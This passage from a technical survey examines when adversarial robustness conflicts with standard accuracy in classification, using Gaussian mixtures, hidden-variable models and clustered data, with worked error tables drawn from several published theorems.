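where I is the identity matrix. The optimal robust classifier is thus the Bayes classifier for data with extra noise of variance τ in every direction. The value of τ is zero without an adversary and rises with the radius.

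The extra noise matters most for features that had little noise to begin with. Take two independent features, one with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the other with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2. Each is right 97.7% of the time on its own. The Bayes classifier gives the narrow feature five times the weight of the wide one, because it has to magnify small differences to make use of them. This also magnifies small perturbations. At an L2 radius of 0.4, τ is about 0.143, and the results are:

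| | Bayes classifier | Optimal robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the narrow feature relative to the wide one | 5 | 1.25 |
| Standard error | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Robust error | 8.3% | 3.6% |

The narrow feature keeps a substantial weight, even though the adversary could cancel its mean by using the whole radius on it. An L-infinity adversary with the same radius could cancel that mean while also perturbing the wide feature, so the optimal robust classifier would drop the narrow feature. With L2 perturbations and independent noise, every informative feature keeps some weight.

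Adding the same variance in every direction leaves the direction of w unchanged only if μ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that it lies along a principal axis of the noise. If all the signal is in one feature and the noise is independent across features, this condition holds however much the other features vary. It can fail even when all features have the same variance. Suppose one feature has mean 2, another has mean zero, and their noise has a correlation of 0.8. By itself, the second feature carries no information about the label, but the Bayes classifier gives it a weight of −0.8 relative to the first to subtract their shared noise. This subtraction helps less against an L2 adversary.

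A theorem from October 2026 gives the same condition in a different setting. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* concerns the kind of network described earlier, which learns each new task from labelled examples. The tasks are copies of one Gaussian mixture, each rotated at random. Theorem E.1 compares the network's standard error after adversarial training, with unlimited tasks and examples, with the Bayes error of each task. The difference is

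- zero, if ε = 0 or r = 1
- a positive constant C, if ε > 0 and r ≥ 2

The number r is how many distinct variances Σ has along the principal axes on which μ has a component, so r is 1 exactly when μ is an eigenvector of Σ. In the example with a wide and a narrow feature, r is 2 and C is about half a percentage point. C is constant across tasks, but it depends on the radius, the mean and the covariance.

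The second case holds because the robust weight along an axis with variance λ is the Bayes weight multiplied by λ/(λ + τ). For the two classifiers to point in the same direction, this factor must be the same on every axis that carries signal. Because τ is positive, the factor differs between any two axes with different variances. The same condition on r determines when ordinary training falls short of the smallest robust error.

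Both results apply to networks with at least r layers and an L2 radius below the length of μ. But the loss of accuracy has little to do with the network. Because the optimal robust classifier is essentially unique, any method that reaches the smallest robust error on these mixtures has the same standard error. (The author discloses that generative AI tools supplied critical ingredients of the paper's proofs, and reports having checked all of them independently. The condition on r follows from the direction rule, so a reader can verify it by hand.)

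The paper's synthetic experiment makes it possible to compare trained networks with these formulas. The inputs have 100 features, of which ten carry signal, each with a different variance, so r is 10. The L2 radius is 0.8. The rows marked "calculated" come from applying the formulas above to the stated means and variances, and the others are averages over five networks that saw 1,000 examples of each task:

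| | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier, calculated | 99.3% | 5.4% |
| Network with ordinary training | 98.4% | 45.1% |
| Network with adversarial training | 94.0% | 77.6% |
| Optimal robust classifier, calculated | 94.3% | 77.8% |

Adversarial training brought the networks to within 0.3 points of the optimum on both measures, so the distribution itself accounts for almost all of their loss of standard accuracy. Networks trained in the ordinary way came close to the Bayes classifier in accuracy and were far more robust, but their robust accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points. Near the Bayes classifier, robustness can differ greatly between classifiers with almost the same accuracy.

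### What changes when data are limited

With enough data, a learner can find the optimal robust classifier. Dan and colleagues estimate the mean and covariance from n examples, compute the adversary's best shift for these estimates and then apply the direction rule. With r now standing for twice D(μ − z\*), they prove that the robust error exceeds its minimum by at most an amount of order

exp(−r²/8) · r · d/n

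The excess vanishes as n grows, and what remains is a classifier with the standard error of the optimal robust direction.

With few examples, the choice of norm affects training in ways that the population-level rule does not predict. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, studied linear classifiers on Gaussian mixtures when the number of examples is proportional to the number of features. When there were few enough examples that a linear classifier could separate them all with a margin that depends on the adversary's strength, L2 adversarial training had no effect on standard accuracy, while L-infinity training reduced it. With more examples, L2 training improved standard accuracy, while L-infinity training first improved it and then reduced it as the perturbation radius grew.

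A learner that already has the Bayes classifier cannot improve its standard accuracy. Adversarial training helps here because the learner has to estimate the weights from limited data, and constraining the weights reduces the estimation error. An experiment can therefore show adversarial training improving accuracy even on a distribution where robustness and accuracy conflict.

### Classes with different covariances

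The direction rule requires both classes to have the same covariance. Otherwise, the Bayes boundary is generally curved and can run very close to one of the classes. Richardson and Weiss studied this case, according to Dobriban and colleagues. As the variance of one class in some direction shrinks towards zero, almost all inputs from that class lie close to the Bayes boundary. When both classes have the same small variance in every direction, almost all inputs lie far from the boundary.

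Even with a single feature, a difference in noise between the classes can make accuracy and robustness conflict. Let both classes be equally frequent and have mean zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for the +1 class and 1 for the −1 class. The Bayes classifier answers +1 within about 0.03 of zero and has a standard error of 1.3%. An adversary with a radius of 0.1 can push every +1 input out of this interval and some −1 inputs into it, so the robust error is 55.2%, worse than the 50% of a constant classifier.

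Widening the interval to 0.13 on each side means the adversary can cause almost no +1 inputs to be misclassified. The classifier mislabels more of the −1 inputs, which raises the standard error to 5.2%, but the robust error falls to 9.2%. The Bayes classifier is essentially unique here, so this comparison is enough to prove that accuracy and robustness conflict, whether or not a still more robust classifier exists. The class means are equal, so they do not contribute to the conflict.

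### One Gaussian cloud divided by a linear rule

In all the models so far, the label comes first and determines where the input is likely to lie. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) instead draw the input first, from a single Gaussian centred at zero, and set the label to the sign of a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They divide the features into blocks, each with its own variance, importance for the label and limit on how far the adversary can move it.

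Tanner and colleagues describe features by their usefulness and robustness. Usefulness is the average of the label times a weighted sum of the features, and robustness is the same average after the adversary has made the sum as unfavourable as possible. A block of features can be useful without being robust if it strongly affects the label but the adversary can move it far.

They then train linear classifiers adversarially and calculate the errors exactly, in the limit where the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. The standard error has a simple form:

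standard error = arccos(c)/π

where c is the correlation between the classifier's score and the noisy sum that sets the label. Protecting the classifier against a perturbation costs accuracy only if it lowers this correlation. Tanner and colleagues report that attack directions fall into two groups, those that force a trade-off and those that a designer can defend against without losing accuracy. They also find that the distinction needs more than one kind of feature. With a single block and plentiful data, every form of adversarial training performs equally well.

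A short calculation shows that, with unlimited data and no other penalty on the weights, training on perturbed data does not reduce accuracy if the squared size of the perturbations is the same multiple of the variance in every block. The classifier then keeps the true weights. Bhagoji and colleagues found the same match between the shapes of the perturbations and the variance for two Gaussian classes. If the perturbations used in training are larger, relative to the variance, in one block than in another, the classifier shifts weight towards the block where they are relatively smaller and loses accuracy.

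A defence that loses no accuracy in this sense may still leave a conflict between accuracy and robustness, because the classifiers in this model always have a boundary through the centre of the cloud. Suppose that the input is one standard normal feature, the label is its sign and the perturbation radius is 0.3. A threshold at zero gives no standard errors, but an adversary can change the prediction for inputs between −0.3 and 0.3, so the robust error is 23.6%. Moving the threshold to 0.3 shifts the interval of robust errors to between 0 and 0.6, which contains fewer inputs because the cloud is densest at its centre. The robust error falls to 22.6%, while the standard error rises from zero to 11.8%.

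Two separate Gaussian classes do not have this problem if the radius is smaller than the distance from each centre to the boundary. Inputs then become more common from the boundary towards either centre, so shifting the boundary exposes more inputs than it protects.

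## How the accuracy loss grows with the size of the perturbation

Accuracy and robustness can conflict at every perturbation radius above zero, yet robustness may require losing almost no accuracy when the radius is small. This is convenient to check for Gaussian classes of unequal frequency, because the optimal robust classifier has an exact formula.

### Why the loss starts so small

The two classes are centred at m and −m with unit noise, and q is the logarithm of the odds against the rarer class. Dobriban and colleagues found that the best threshold against an L2 adversary is q/(2(m − ε)). In powers of ε, this is

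q/(2m) + qε/(2m²) + smaller terms

The first term is the Bayes threshold, so for small ε the threshold moves in proportion to ε. The standard error is at its minimum at the Bayes threshold, where its slope is zero. A small step s away from a minimum raises the error in proportion to s². If h is the density of either class at the Bayes threshold, multiplied by its frequency, the step costs about mhs², which gives

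loss of standard accuracy ≈ hq²ε²/(4m³)

The robust error grows faster. The adversary can defeat the classifier on +1 inputs up to ε above the threshold and on −1 inputs up to ε below it, so

smallest robust error ≈ Bayes error + 2hε

With m = 1 and a rarer class that makes up 20% of inputs, h is about 0.076. The approximations and the exact values, in percentage points, are:

| Radius | Accuracy loss, approximate | Accuracy loss, exact | Rise in smallest robust error, approximate | Rise in smallest robust error, exact |
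|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.044 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 7.6 | 7.4 |

Doubling the perturbation radius from 0.05 to 0.1 multiplies the accuracy loss by 4.4 and the rise in robust error by 2. At a radius of 0.5, the approximation underestimates the accuracy loss by more than half.

The gain in robustness from moving the threshold is just as small. At a radius of 0.1, the optimal robust classifier's robust error is only 0.044 points lower than the Bayes classifier's, while the adversary adds about 1.6 points to the error of both. Accuracy and robustness do conflict here, but so slightly that a designer could ignore it.

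The same expansion works for any single threshold between two smooth densities. If a and b are the slopes of the weighted densities of the +1 and −1 classes at the Bayes threshold, with +1 above it, then

loss of standard accuracy ≈ ε²(a + b)²/(2(a − b))

The loss is smaller when the two slopes nearly cancel, as they do for mirror-image classes, and larger when a − b is small, which means that the classes separate slowly on either side of the threshold.

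If the densities jump at the boundary, the loss can grow in proportion to ε instead. In Frank's example of a sparse −1 interval between two denser +1 intervals, the loss is exactly 0.4ε for ε below 1/8.

In general, the accuracy loss also cannot exceed the boundary error of the Bayes classifier. An optimal robust classifier has a robust error no higher than the Bayes classifier's, so any extra standard error must come with at least as large a reduction in boundary error.

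### Small changes to many features

The weak-feature model of Tsipras and colleagues is only an apparent exception. A tiny change to each feature almost completely defeats an accurate classifier in this model, but the changes add up across features. An L-infinity adversary can change a weighted sum by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. If d features have equal weights and the weights have Euclidean length 1, each weight is 1/√d and the adversary can change the sum by ε√d, which is also the L2 length of a perturbation that moves every feature by ε. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 1 regardless of d.

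In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features and a radius of 0.06, ε√d is 6, so the adversary can move the useful sum by six standard deviations. A small-ε expansion does not apply to a shift this large.

We can see both regimes by splitting the model according to the strong feature. Among inputs whose strong feature is +1, 95% have the label +1 and 5% have the label −1, and the weak features separate these two groups with m = η√d = 3. The inputs whose strong feature is −1 are a mirror image. So the model is two copies of the unequal-frequency Gaussian problem, with ε√d in place of ε. The threshold formula then gives the optimal robust classifier at every radius below η, beyond which following the strong feature is optimal (up to radius 1):

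| Radius per feature | ε√d | Standard error, optimal robust | Robust error, optimal robust | Robust error, Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.05% | 0.13% | 0.14% |
| 0.015 | 1.5 | 0.11% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| 0.024 | 2.4 | 1.5% | 4.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.03 | 3 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 33.1% |
| 0.06 | 6 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 99.4% |

Robustness at a radius of 0.003 lowers accuracy by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies at radii of 0.06 (the last row) and above.

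If the number of features is fixed, then, the loss vanishes as the radius shrinks, but at a given radius it can grow with the number of features. Suppose the classes again have m = 1 and a 20% minority, the signal is spread equally over d features, and an L-infinity adversary can move each feature by 0.005. With 100 features, the adversary can move the useful sum by 0.05, and the loss is 0.01 points. With 10,000 features, it can move the sum by 0.5, and the loss is 2.5 points.

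### A bound for any predictor

The calculations so far depend on knowing the distribution. Bahmani (2024), in *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, gives a lower bound that holds for any predictor and any distribution. It concerns the standard risk and the robust risk, which are the average losses without and with an adversary. The loss function has to satisfy a kind of triangle inequality, and Bahmani shows that squared error, a common loss for predicted probabilities and the plain count of mistakes all do. For the count of mistakes, the risks are the standard and robust errors, and their sum is at least the larger of two probabilities:

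- that an allowed perturbation can change the classifier's prediction
- that two labels drawn independently for the same input differ

The first part holds because a classifier that gives different answers at x and x + δ must be wrong about the original label at one of them.

This classification bound limits how accurate and robust one classifier can be, but it cannot show that accuracy and robustness conflict. By the argument for the first part, the robust error alone is at least the first probability, since leaving the input unchanged is an allowed perturbation. The second probability is at most twice the Bayes error, and neither the standard nor the robust error can be below the Bayes error anyway.

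The balanced Gaussian classes from the first section, with m = 2 and an L2 radius of 1.5, illustrate the limitation. Robustness requires no loss of accuracy for these classes, yet the two errors must add up to at least 30.8%, because an adversary can change the Bayes classifier's prediction on 30.8% of inputs. Their actual sum is 33.1%.

Bahmani summarizes the trade-off as a cost that arises when no nearly optimal predictor is smooth. To turn the bound into a proof of conflict, we also need a predictor that is more robust than the accurate ones. Linear regression provides a case where this is easy. Let

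Y = θ·X + Z

where X has d independent features with mean zero and variance 1, and Z is independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². With squared error as the loss, Bahmani's bound says that

standard risk + robust risk ≥ ⅓ · average of the largest squared change in the prediction

(The paper has 1/6 because it defines the loss as half the squared error.)

Suppose d is 10,000, every coefficient in θ is 0.01, σ is 0.1 and an L-infinity adversary has a radius of 0.02. The coefficients add up to 100, so the adversary can move the prediction θ·X by 2. The lower bound on the sum of the standard and robust risks is 4/3. The standard risk of θ·X is 0.01, so its robust risk is at least 1.32. A predictor that always returns zero has standard and robust risks both equal to 1.01. Accuracy and robustness conflict here because θ·X is the only predictor with the smallest standard risk, and the zero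 predictor has a lower robust risk.

If all the signal is instead in one feature, with a coefficient of 1 and the same noise and radius, the adversary can move the prediction by only 0.02. If the noise is normal, the robust risk of θ·X is 0.014, barely above its standard risk.

This comparison also shows a mistake in how the paper treats dimension. Bahmani concludes that, at a fixed ratio of signal to noise, no one can guarantee robustness to L-infinity perturbations much larger than 1/√d. This holds when the coefficients are evenly spread, as in the first calculation, but not for every θ. The derivation uses 1/d as the largest possible value of ‖θ‖₂²/‖θ‖₁², but 1/d is the smallest. The largest is 1, which occurs when θ has a single nonzero coefficient.

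### How far the decision boundary moves

For classification, Morris and colleagues bound the Hausdorff distance between the decision regions of the Bayes classifier and an optimal robust classifier. This is the greatest distance from any point in either region to the other region. It is a demanding measure because it would be large if the robust classifier answered +1 in a small area far from the Bayes classifier's +1 region, even if almost no inputs fell there.

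Their theorem covers two classes and perturbations bounded in any norm. In any bounded part of the input space, and for radii up to 1, the distance is at most

- C√ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners
- Cε if the boundary is smooth, in a sense that depends on the norm

where C depends on the distribution, the norm and the part of the space, but not on ε.

The theorem's non-degeneracy condition requires both weighted class densities to be continuous, with no abrupt changes near the Bayes boundary, and their sum to be positive everywhere. Their difference must also grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. In one dimension, this last requirement keeps a − b in the earlier formula away from zero. It also makes the Bayes classifier unique, apart from differences of probability zero. Gaussian classes with the same covariance meet the condition, but alternating labels violate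 it because their densities jump.

The proof starts by supposing that the robust classifier's +1 region reaches a point at distance D from the Bayes +1 region. Changing the answer to −1 on a ball around that point protects −1 inputs within some radius r from perturbations, but makes +1 inputs within r + 2ε vulnerable to them. The larger ball has (1 + 2ε/r)^d times the volume of the smaller one, or about 1 + 2dε/r times when ε is small. Near that point, −1 inputs are denser than +1 inputs by a margin proportional to D, so the change lowers the robust error unless D is at most of order dε/r.

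Near a boundary with corners, the proof uses a ball of radius r = D/2, which gives a distance of order √(dε). Next to a smooth boundary, a ball whose radius does not shrink with D fits, and the distance is of order dε.

Morris and colleagues use a heuristic calculation at a corner to argue that √ε is probably the best possible rate. Rounding off the tip of a wedge-shaped region to a depth r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which reduces boundary error by order εr. It also adds standard error of order r³, because the tip is small and the classes are nearly balanced there. The two changes balance when r is of order √ε. For smooth boundaries, no rate faster than ε is possible in general, since the Gaussian threshold moves by about 0.69ε in the 20% example.

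A curved Bayes boundary can also make accuracy and robustness conflict. On a line, the best robust threshold depends only on the weighted densities at distance ε on either side. When the boundary is a circle of radius 1 around the +1 region, each density also counts in proportion to the length of its circle. At ε = 0.1, the outer circle is 22% longer than the inner one. If the densities mirror each other across the Bayes boundary, the adversary therefore threatens more −1 inputs just outside than +1 inputs just inside, and a slightly smaller circle gives lower robust error.

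Morris and Murray had already proved convergence in this sense in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024), which the later paper credits with a rate of ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of features. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, this expression is 0.96, compared with 0.1 for √ε. The later paper's constants still depend on d, and for smooth boundaries C grows in proportion to d if the other properties of the densities stay fixed.

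The theorem gives an upper bound on how far apart the two classifiers can be. The bound also holds when they are identical, so the theorem neither proves that accuracy and robustness conflict nor limits robustness. Its "geometric accuracy" differs from standard accuracy, but we can convert one into the other when the boundary is smooth. The classifiers then disagree only in a strip whose width is of order ε, and within it the two weighted densities differ by at most order ε. The accuracy lost in any bounded region is therefore at most of order ε², as in the Gaussian example.

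Morris and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the same rates hold for classifiers that minimize robust error on a finite sample, but the sample must be very large. For smooth boundaries, it must contain somewhat more than ε^(−2d) examples, ignoring constants, where d is the number of features. With ten features and ε = 0.1, ε^(−2d) is 10²⁰.

### When there are several Bayes classifiers

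If the two labels are equally likely throughout some region, either label is an optimal prediction there without an adversary, so there is more than one Bayes classifier. Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, studied which of these the optimal robust classifiers approach as ε shrinks. They divide the boundary error by ε and call the result the perimeter. For continuous densities, as ε goes to zero, the perimeter approaches the size of the decision boundary (its length, in two dimensions), weighted by how common inputs are along it. All Bayes classifiers have the same standard error, so the optimal robust classifiers approach one with the smallest limiting perimeter.

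Suppose that inputs between −1 and 1 are labeled +1 or −1 with equal probability, inputs above 1 are always labeled +1, and inputs below −1 are always labeled −1. Any threshold between −1 and 1 then gives a Bayes classifier. If inputs are rarest near 0.2, a threshold near 0.2 leaves the fewest inputs close enough for the adversary to push across it. Choosing this threshold does not reduce standard accuracy, so the difference in robustness between these Bayes classifiers is not evidence of a conflict between robustness and accuracy.

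Bungert and Stinson prove that optimal robust classifiers approach a Bayes classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter, at least along some sequence of shrinking perturbation radii. The proof needs an additional regularity condition, which holds if the densities are continuous and that Bayes classifier has a smooth enough boundary.

Their own example shows why the condition matters. Inputs between −1 and 1 again get their labels by coin toss, and each class has a weighted density of 2/16 there. Inputs to the left of −1 are all labelled −1, with density 3/16, and inputs to the right of 1 are all labelled +1, with density 5/16. The limiting perimeter is 3/16 for a threshold at −1 and 4/16 for any other threshold up to 1, which suggests that the thresholds of robust classifiers should approach −1.

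A direct calculation, however, gives a robust error of (4 + 5ε)/16 for a threshold at −1 and (4 + 4ε)/16 for a threshold at zero. Every threshold from −1 + ε to 1 − ε attains this lower value, and pairing each −1 input with a +1 input 2ε to its right shows that no classifier can do better. To benefit from the smaller perimeter, the threshold would have to move left of −1 by ε, where the increase in standard error outweighs this gain. The regularity condition therefore fails, and robustness does not favour the threshold at −1.

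## Distributions where one classifier is both accurate and robust

In the conflicts described so far, an adversary can move inputs with different labels to the same point, so no classifier can be right about both. If the classes are far enough apart, the adversary cannot do this.

### Classes more than twice the radius apart

Suppose that the class separation, the smallest distance between two inputs with different labels, is greater than 2ε. Label every point with the class nearest to it, where the distance to a class is the distance to its closest possible input. Now let the adversary move an input x to a point x′ at most ε away. The distance from x′ to the class of x is at most ε. For any input z with a different label, the triangle inequality gives

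‖x′ − z‖ ≥ ‖x − z‖ − ‖x − x′‖ > 2ε − ε = ε

so x′ is still closest to the class of x. The nearest-class rule therefore has no standard error and no robust error, in any norm and with any number of classes.

Separation is also necessary for zero robust error. If two inputs have different labels and are at most 2ε apart, any classifier makes a robust error on at least one of them, by the pairing argument used for the alternating labels. Such pairs must therefore have probability zero.

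If we move the alternating intervals apart so that empty gaps wider than 2ε separate them, the labels still alternate, but one classifier can be both accurate and robust.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved the theorem with a smooth score, which is closer to what a neural network computes. For two classes with separation 2r, the score is

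f(x) = (distance from x to the −1 class − distance from x to the +1 class) / 2r

and the prediction is its sign. Moving x by some length changes each distance by at most that length, so the slope of f is never more than 1/r. On every possible input, f is at least 1 in absolute value and has the correct sign. A perturbation shorter than r changes f by less than 1, so it cannot change the prediction. For more classes, Yang and colleagues use one score per class, the distance to that class divided by r, and pick the class with the smallest score. (They also allow a perturbation of length exactly r. The theorem can fail there, because two inputs exactly 2r apart can both reach their midpoint.)

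Separation in a sample does not prove that the whole distribution is separated. The weak-feature model of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features and a radius of 0.06, is an example. In a sample of 50,000 inputs, any two with opposite labels will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, over thirty times the 0.12 that the theorem requires. Yet a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy on this distribution. The two classes overlap because the noise in each feature has no upper limit, but close pairs are far too rare to appear in a sample. Yang and colleagues, who measured distances between images, acknowledge that measurements on a dataset do not guarantee a perfect classifier for the distribution behind it.

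A few close pairs do little harm if they account for little of the probability. Suppose the remaining classes are separated once we set aside 1% of inputs. The nearest-class rule for the other 99% then has a robust error of at most 1%. Since standard error never exceeds robust error, every optimal robust classifier also has a standard error of at most 1%. In general,

loss of standard accuracy ≤ smallest robust error − Bayes error

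so a distribution with a small enough robust error cannot have a large conflict.

Finding the robust classifier can still take more data than finding an accurate one. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives an example in the plane where many straight lines separate the two classes with perfect accuracy, but only one has the largest possible margin on both sides. A learner needs examples from the edges of the classes to locate that line.

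### Inputs generated from a few hidden variables

Gaussian classes overlap, so the separation theorem does not apply to them. But if many input features depend on the same few hidden variables, an adversary may have to change many of those features to have much effect.

Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, study inputs with d features that depend on k hidden variables, where k is smaller than d. The label is +1 or −1, the hidden variables z follow N(yμ, I), and the input is

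x = φ(Wz)

where W is a d × k matrix and φ is an increasing function, applied to each feature separately, whose slope is at least some positive constant c. The adversary changes x and not z.

Let σ be the smallest factor by which W stretches any vector of hidden variables (its smallest singular value). The Bayes classifier recovers z from x and then classifies z. An L2 perturbation of length ε shifts the recovered z by at most ε/(cσ), so the adversary is effectively attacking the hidden variables with this smaller radius. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that

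boundary error of the Bayes classifier ≤ ε / (√(2π) · cσ)

As σ grows with ε fixed, the boundary error approaches zero. The Bayes classifier's robust error then approaches the smallest possible, so robustness requires almost no loss of accuracy. A similar limit holds for a second model, in which z is drawn from a single Gaussian distribution and a weighted sum of the hidden variables determines the probability of each label.

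In their main example, φ leaves its input unchanged and W stretches all directions equally, by √(d/k). The effective radius is then ε√(k/d). With equally frequent classes this model has no conflict for any d, provided the effective radius is below the length of μ, so a case with unequal frequencies is more informative. Let μ have length 1, let the rarer class make up 20% of inputs and let the L2 radius be 0.5. The threshold formula for Gaussian classes of unequal frequency gives:

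| Input features per hidden variable | Effective radius | Smallest robust error | Loss of standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18.6% | 2.48 points |
| 25 | 0.1 | 12.8% | 0.044 points |
| 100 | 0.05 | 12.0% | 0.010 points |

Javanmard and Mehrabi summarize their results in terms of the ratio d/k, but this ratio alone does not determine the conflict. Adding features that are always zero increases d, but W stretches the hidden variables no further, so the effective radius and the conflict stay the same. The conflict shrinks in the table because each additional feature carries more of the signal, which moves the class centres apart in the input space while the adversary's radius stays fixed.

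The norm matters too. For an L-infinity adversary, the theorem requires ε√d/σ to go to zero, but in the main example this quantity equals ε√k, which does not depend on d. The requirement is sufficient but not necessary, so we need an example to show that the conflict can persist. Suppose every input feature is an exact copy of one hidden variable. An L-infinity adversary can move every copy by ε, which moves the hidden variable by ε regardless of how many copies there are. With the same class frequencies and a radius of 0.5, robustness lowers standard accuracy by 2.48 points whether there are ten features or a million.

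The hidden structure doesn't make every classifier robust. Javanmard and Mehrabi consider one that uses only the first input feature and so ignores the redundancy. If that feature has unit noise, an adversary with a radius of 1 can flip the classifier's correct prediction on at least 26% of inputs, regardless of d and k. However, a learner doesn't need to know W in advance. Javanmard and Mehrabi also prove that the boundary error vanishes for an adversarially trained linear classifier if φ leaves its input unchanged and σ grows fast enough.

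To test the idea on more complex data, they fitted Gaussian mixtures with a limited number of hidden variables to MNIST images of zeros and sixes and generated new images from the mixtures, which let them compute the Bayes classifier for the generated images. They attacked one generated image of a six from each of three models, increasing the L2 radius until the Bayes classifier failed. It failed at a radius of 22.6 with one hidden variable, 11 with ten and 7 with a hundred. At a fixed radius of 12, the measured boundary error also fell towards zero as the number of hidden variables decreased. But they designed the perturbations against a separately trained neural network, so a direct attack on the Bayes classifier might have succeeded at a smaller radius.

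### Clusters with perpendicular centres

Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, study a Gaussian mixture for which they can find almost exactly the strongest L2 attack that an accurate classifier can withstand. The data consist of K equally frequent clusters in D dimensions. The cluster centres have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so any two are √2 apart. K₁ clusters have the label +1 and the other K₂ have the label −1. The noise in each direction has variance α²/D.

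The noise moves an input a distance of about α, which may be as large as the distance from the origin to a centre. But in high dimensions, almost none of this movement is towards another centre. The noise has a standard deviation of only α/√D along the line between two centres.

No classifier can withstand a radius of √2/2, or about 0.707. To see why, match each +1 cluster with a different −1 cluster until one label runs out. Within a matched pair, moving every input of one cluster by the difference between the centres reproduces the other cluster exactly. The two inputs in each resulting pair are √2 apart, so any classifier loses at least one. This gives

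robust error ≥ min(K₁, K₂)/K at radius √2/2

The Bayes classifier almost reaches this limit. It behaves nearly like a rule that returns the label of the closest cluster centre. With twelve +1 clusters, eight −1 clusters, D = 2,000 and α = 1, a direct calculation shows that the nearest-centre rule has a robust error below 0.001% at a radius of 0.6. At 0.707, every classifier has a robust error of at least 40%. The loss of standard accuracy cannot exceed the smallest robust error, so accuracy and robustness barely conflict below the limit.

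Ordinary training often fails to find this classifier. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) describes earlier work by Frei and others on two-layer ReLU networks, in which each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if it is negative. When trained on clusters like these, such a network becomes accurate but not robust to small perturbations, although a much more robust classifier exists.

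The reason is that the neurons learn the average direction of a whole class instead of the individual clusters. According to Min and Vidal, the trained network is approximately proportional to

max(0, x · μ₊) − max(0, x · μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average centres of the two classes, rescaled to length 1. Suppose each class has ten clusters. An input at a +1 centre then has a score of only 1/√10, or about 0.316, because μ₊ points partly towards nine other clusters. The adversary can cancel this score by moving the input 0.158 away from μ₊ and 0.158 towards μ₋, a total distance of 0.224. With K clusters divided equally between the classes, the distance is 1/√K. The nearest-centre rule withstands almost 0.707 however many clusters there are.

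Min and Vidal replace each neuron's response, max(0, x · w), with a rescaled version raised to a power p greater than 2, so that the neuron responds strongly only to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights w. During training, the weights of each active neuron then turn towards a single cluster centre μₖ. The resulting classifier compares the sum of max(0, x · μₖ)ᵖ over the +1 clusters with the same sum over the −1 clusters.

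A high power p makes it harder for an adversary starting from a +1 centre to raise the total for the −1 clusters. With p = 1, spreading a perturbation over many −1 clusters raises the total more than putting it all into one. With p above 2, spreading it raises the total less, so the adversary does best to move straight towards one −1 centre, which requires a distance of √2/2.

The main theorem covers training without adversarial examples by gradient flow, which is idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the noise is small, the dimension is high and there are enough examples per cluster, the trained network withstands L2 perturbations up to √2/2 minus a term that shrinks with the noise. The network must start with very small weights, and each neuron's initial direction must be clearly closer to one cluster centre than to any other.

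Random starting weights do not satisfy this last condition in high dimensions, but in Min and Vidal's experiments, training from them still found the robust classifier. Adding layers to the ReLU network or switching to tanh, another common response function, did not make it robust. Ordinary training can therefore find a nearly optimal robust classifier here, but only if the network suits the cluster structure.

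### Conflicts that come from the allowed classifiers

A designer who considers only some classifiers may see a conflict that the distribution does not have. Nakkiran's distribution of coordinates that equal the label with probability 0.51, described earlier, makes this easy to calculate. The adversary may move each coordinate by 1/2. The classifiers below add up some of the coordinates and return the sign of the sum:

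| Coordinates in the sum | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| 3 | 48.5% | 86.7% |
| 9 | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| 101 | 42.0% | over 99.99% |
| 22,500 | 0.13% | 100% |
| 22,500, each rounded first | 0.13% | 0.13% |

Within this family, the most robust classifier uses a single coordinate and is hardly better than chance. Nakkiran's Theorem 2 states the trade-off for all such sums: at any given radius there is a constant γ for which

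robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1

however many coordinates there are. The last row escapes the inequality because rounding is not linear. (The theorem claims to cover radii from 0.01 to 1, but it fails between 0.01 and 0.02. Each coordinate times the label averages 0.02, so an adversary with a smaller radius cannot cancel the sum.)

An early example by Fawzi and colleagues uses images of vertical and horizontal lines. In the two-by-two-pixel case, a +1 image has a vertical line on the left or right, and a −1 image has a horizontal line at the top or bottom. Pixels on the line start at 1 and the others at 0. Every pixel then increases by 0.01 in the +1 images and decreases by 0.01 in the −1 images. The four images are equally frequent, and the adversary can change an image by up to 0.1 in L2 norm.

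A linear classifier cannot use the direction of the line on all four images. The two vertical images add up to the same total in every pixel as the two horizontal ones, apart from the small change in brightness. For any linear classifier, add up the distances of the four images from its boundary, counting a distance as negative if the image is on the wrong side. The sum is at most 0.08. If all four images are on the correct side, each is therefore within 0.08 of the boundary, and the adversary can push every one across. A classifier that gives up on one image can keep the other three half a unit from the boundary:

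| | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Any fully accurate linear classifier | 0% | 100% |
| Most robust linear classifier | 25% | 25% |
| Nearest-class rule | 0% | 0% |

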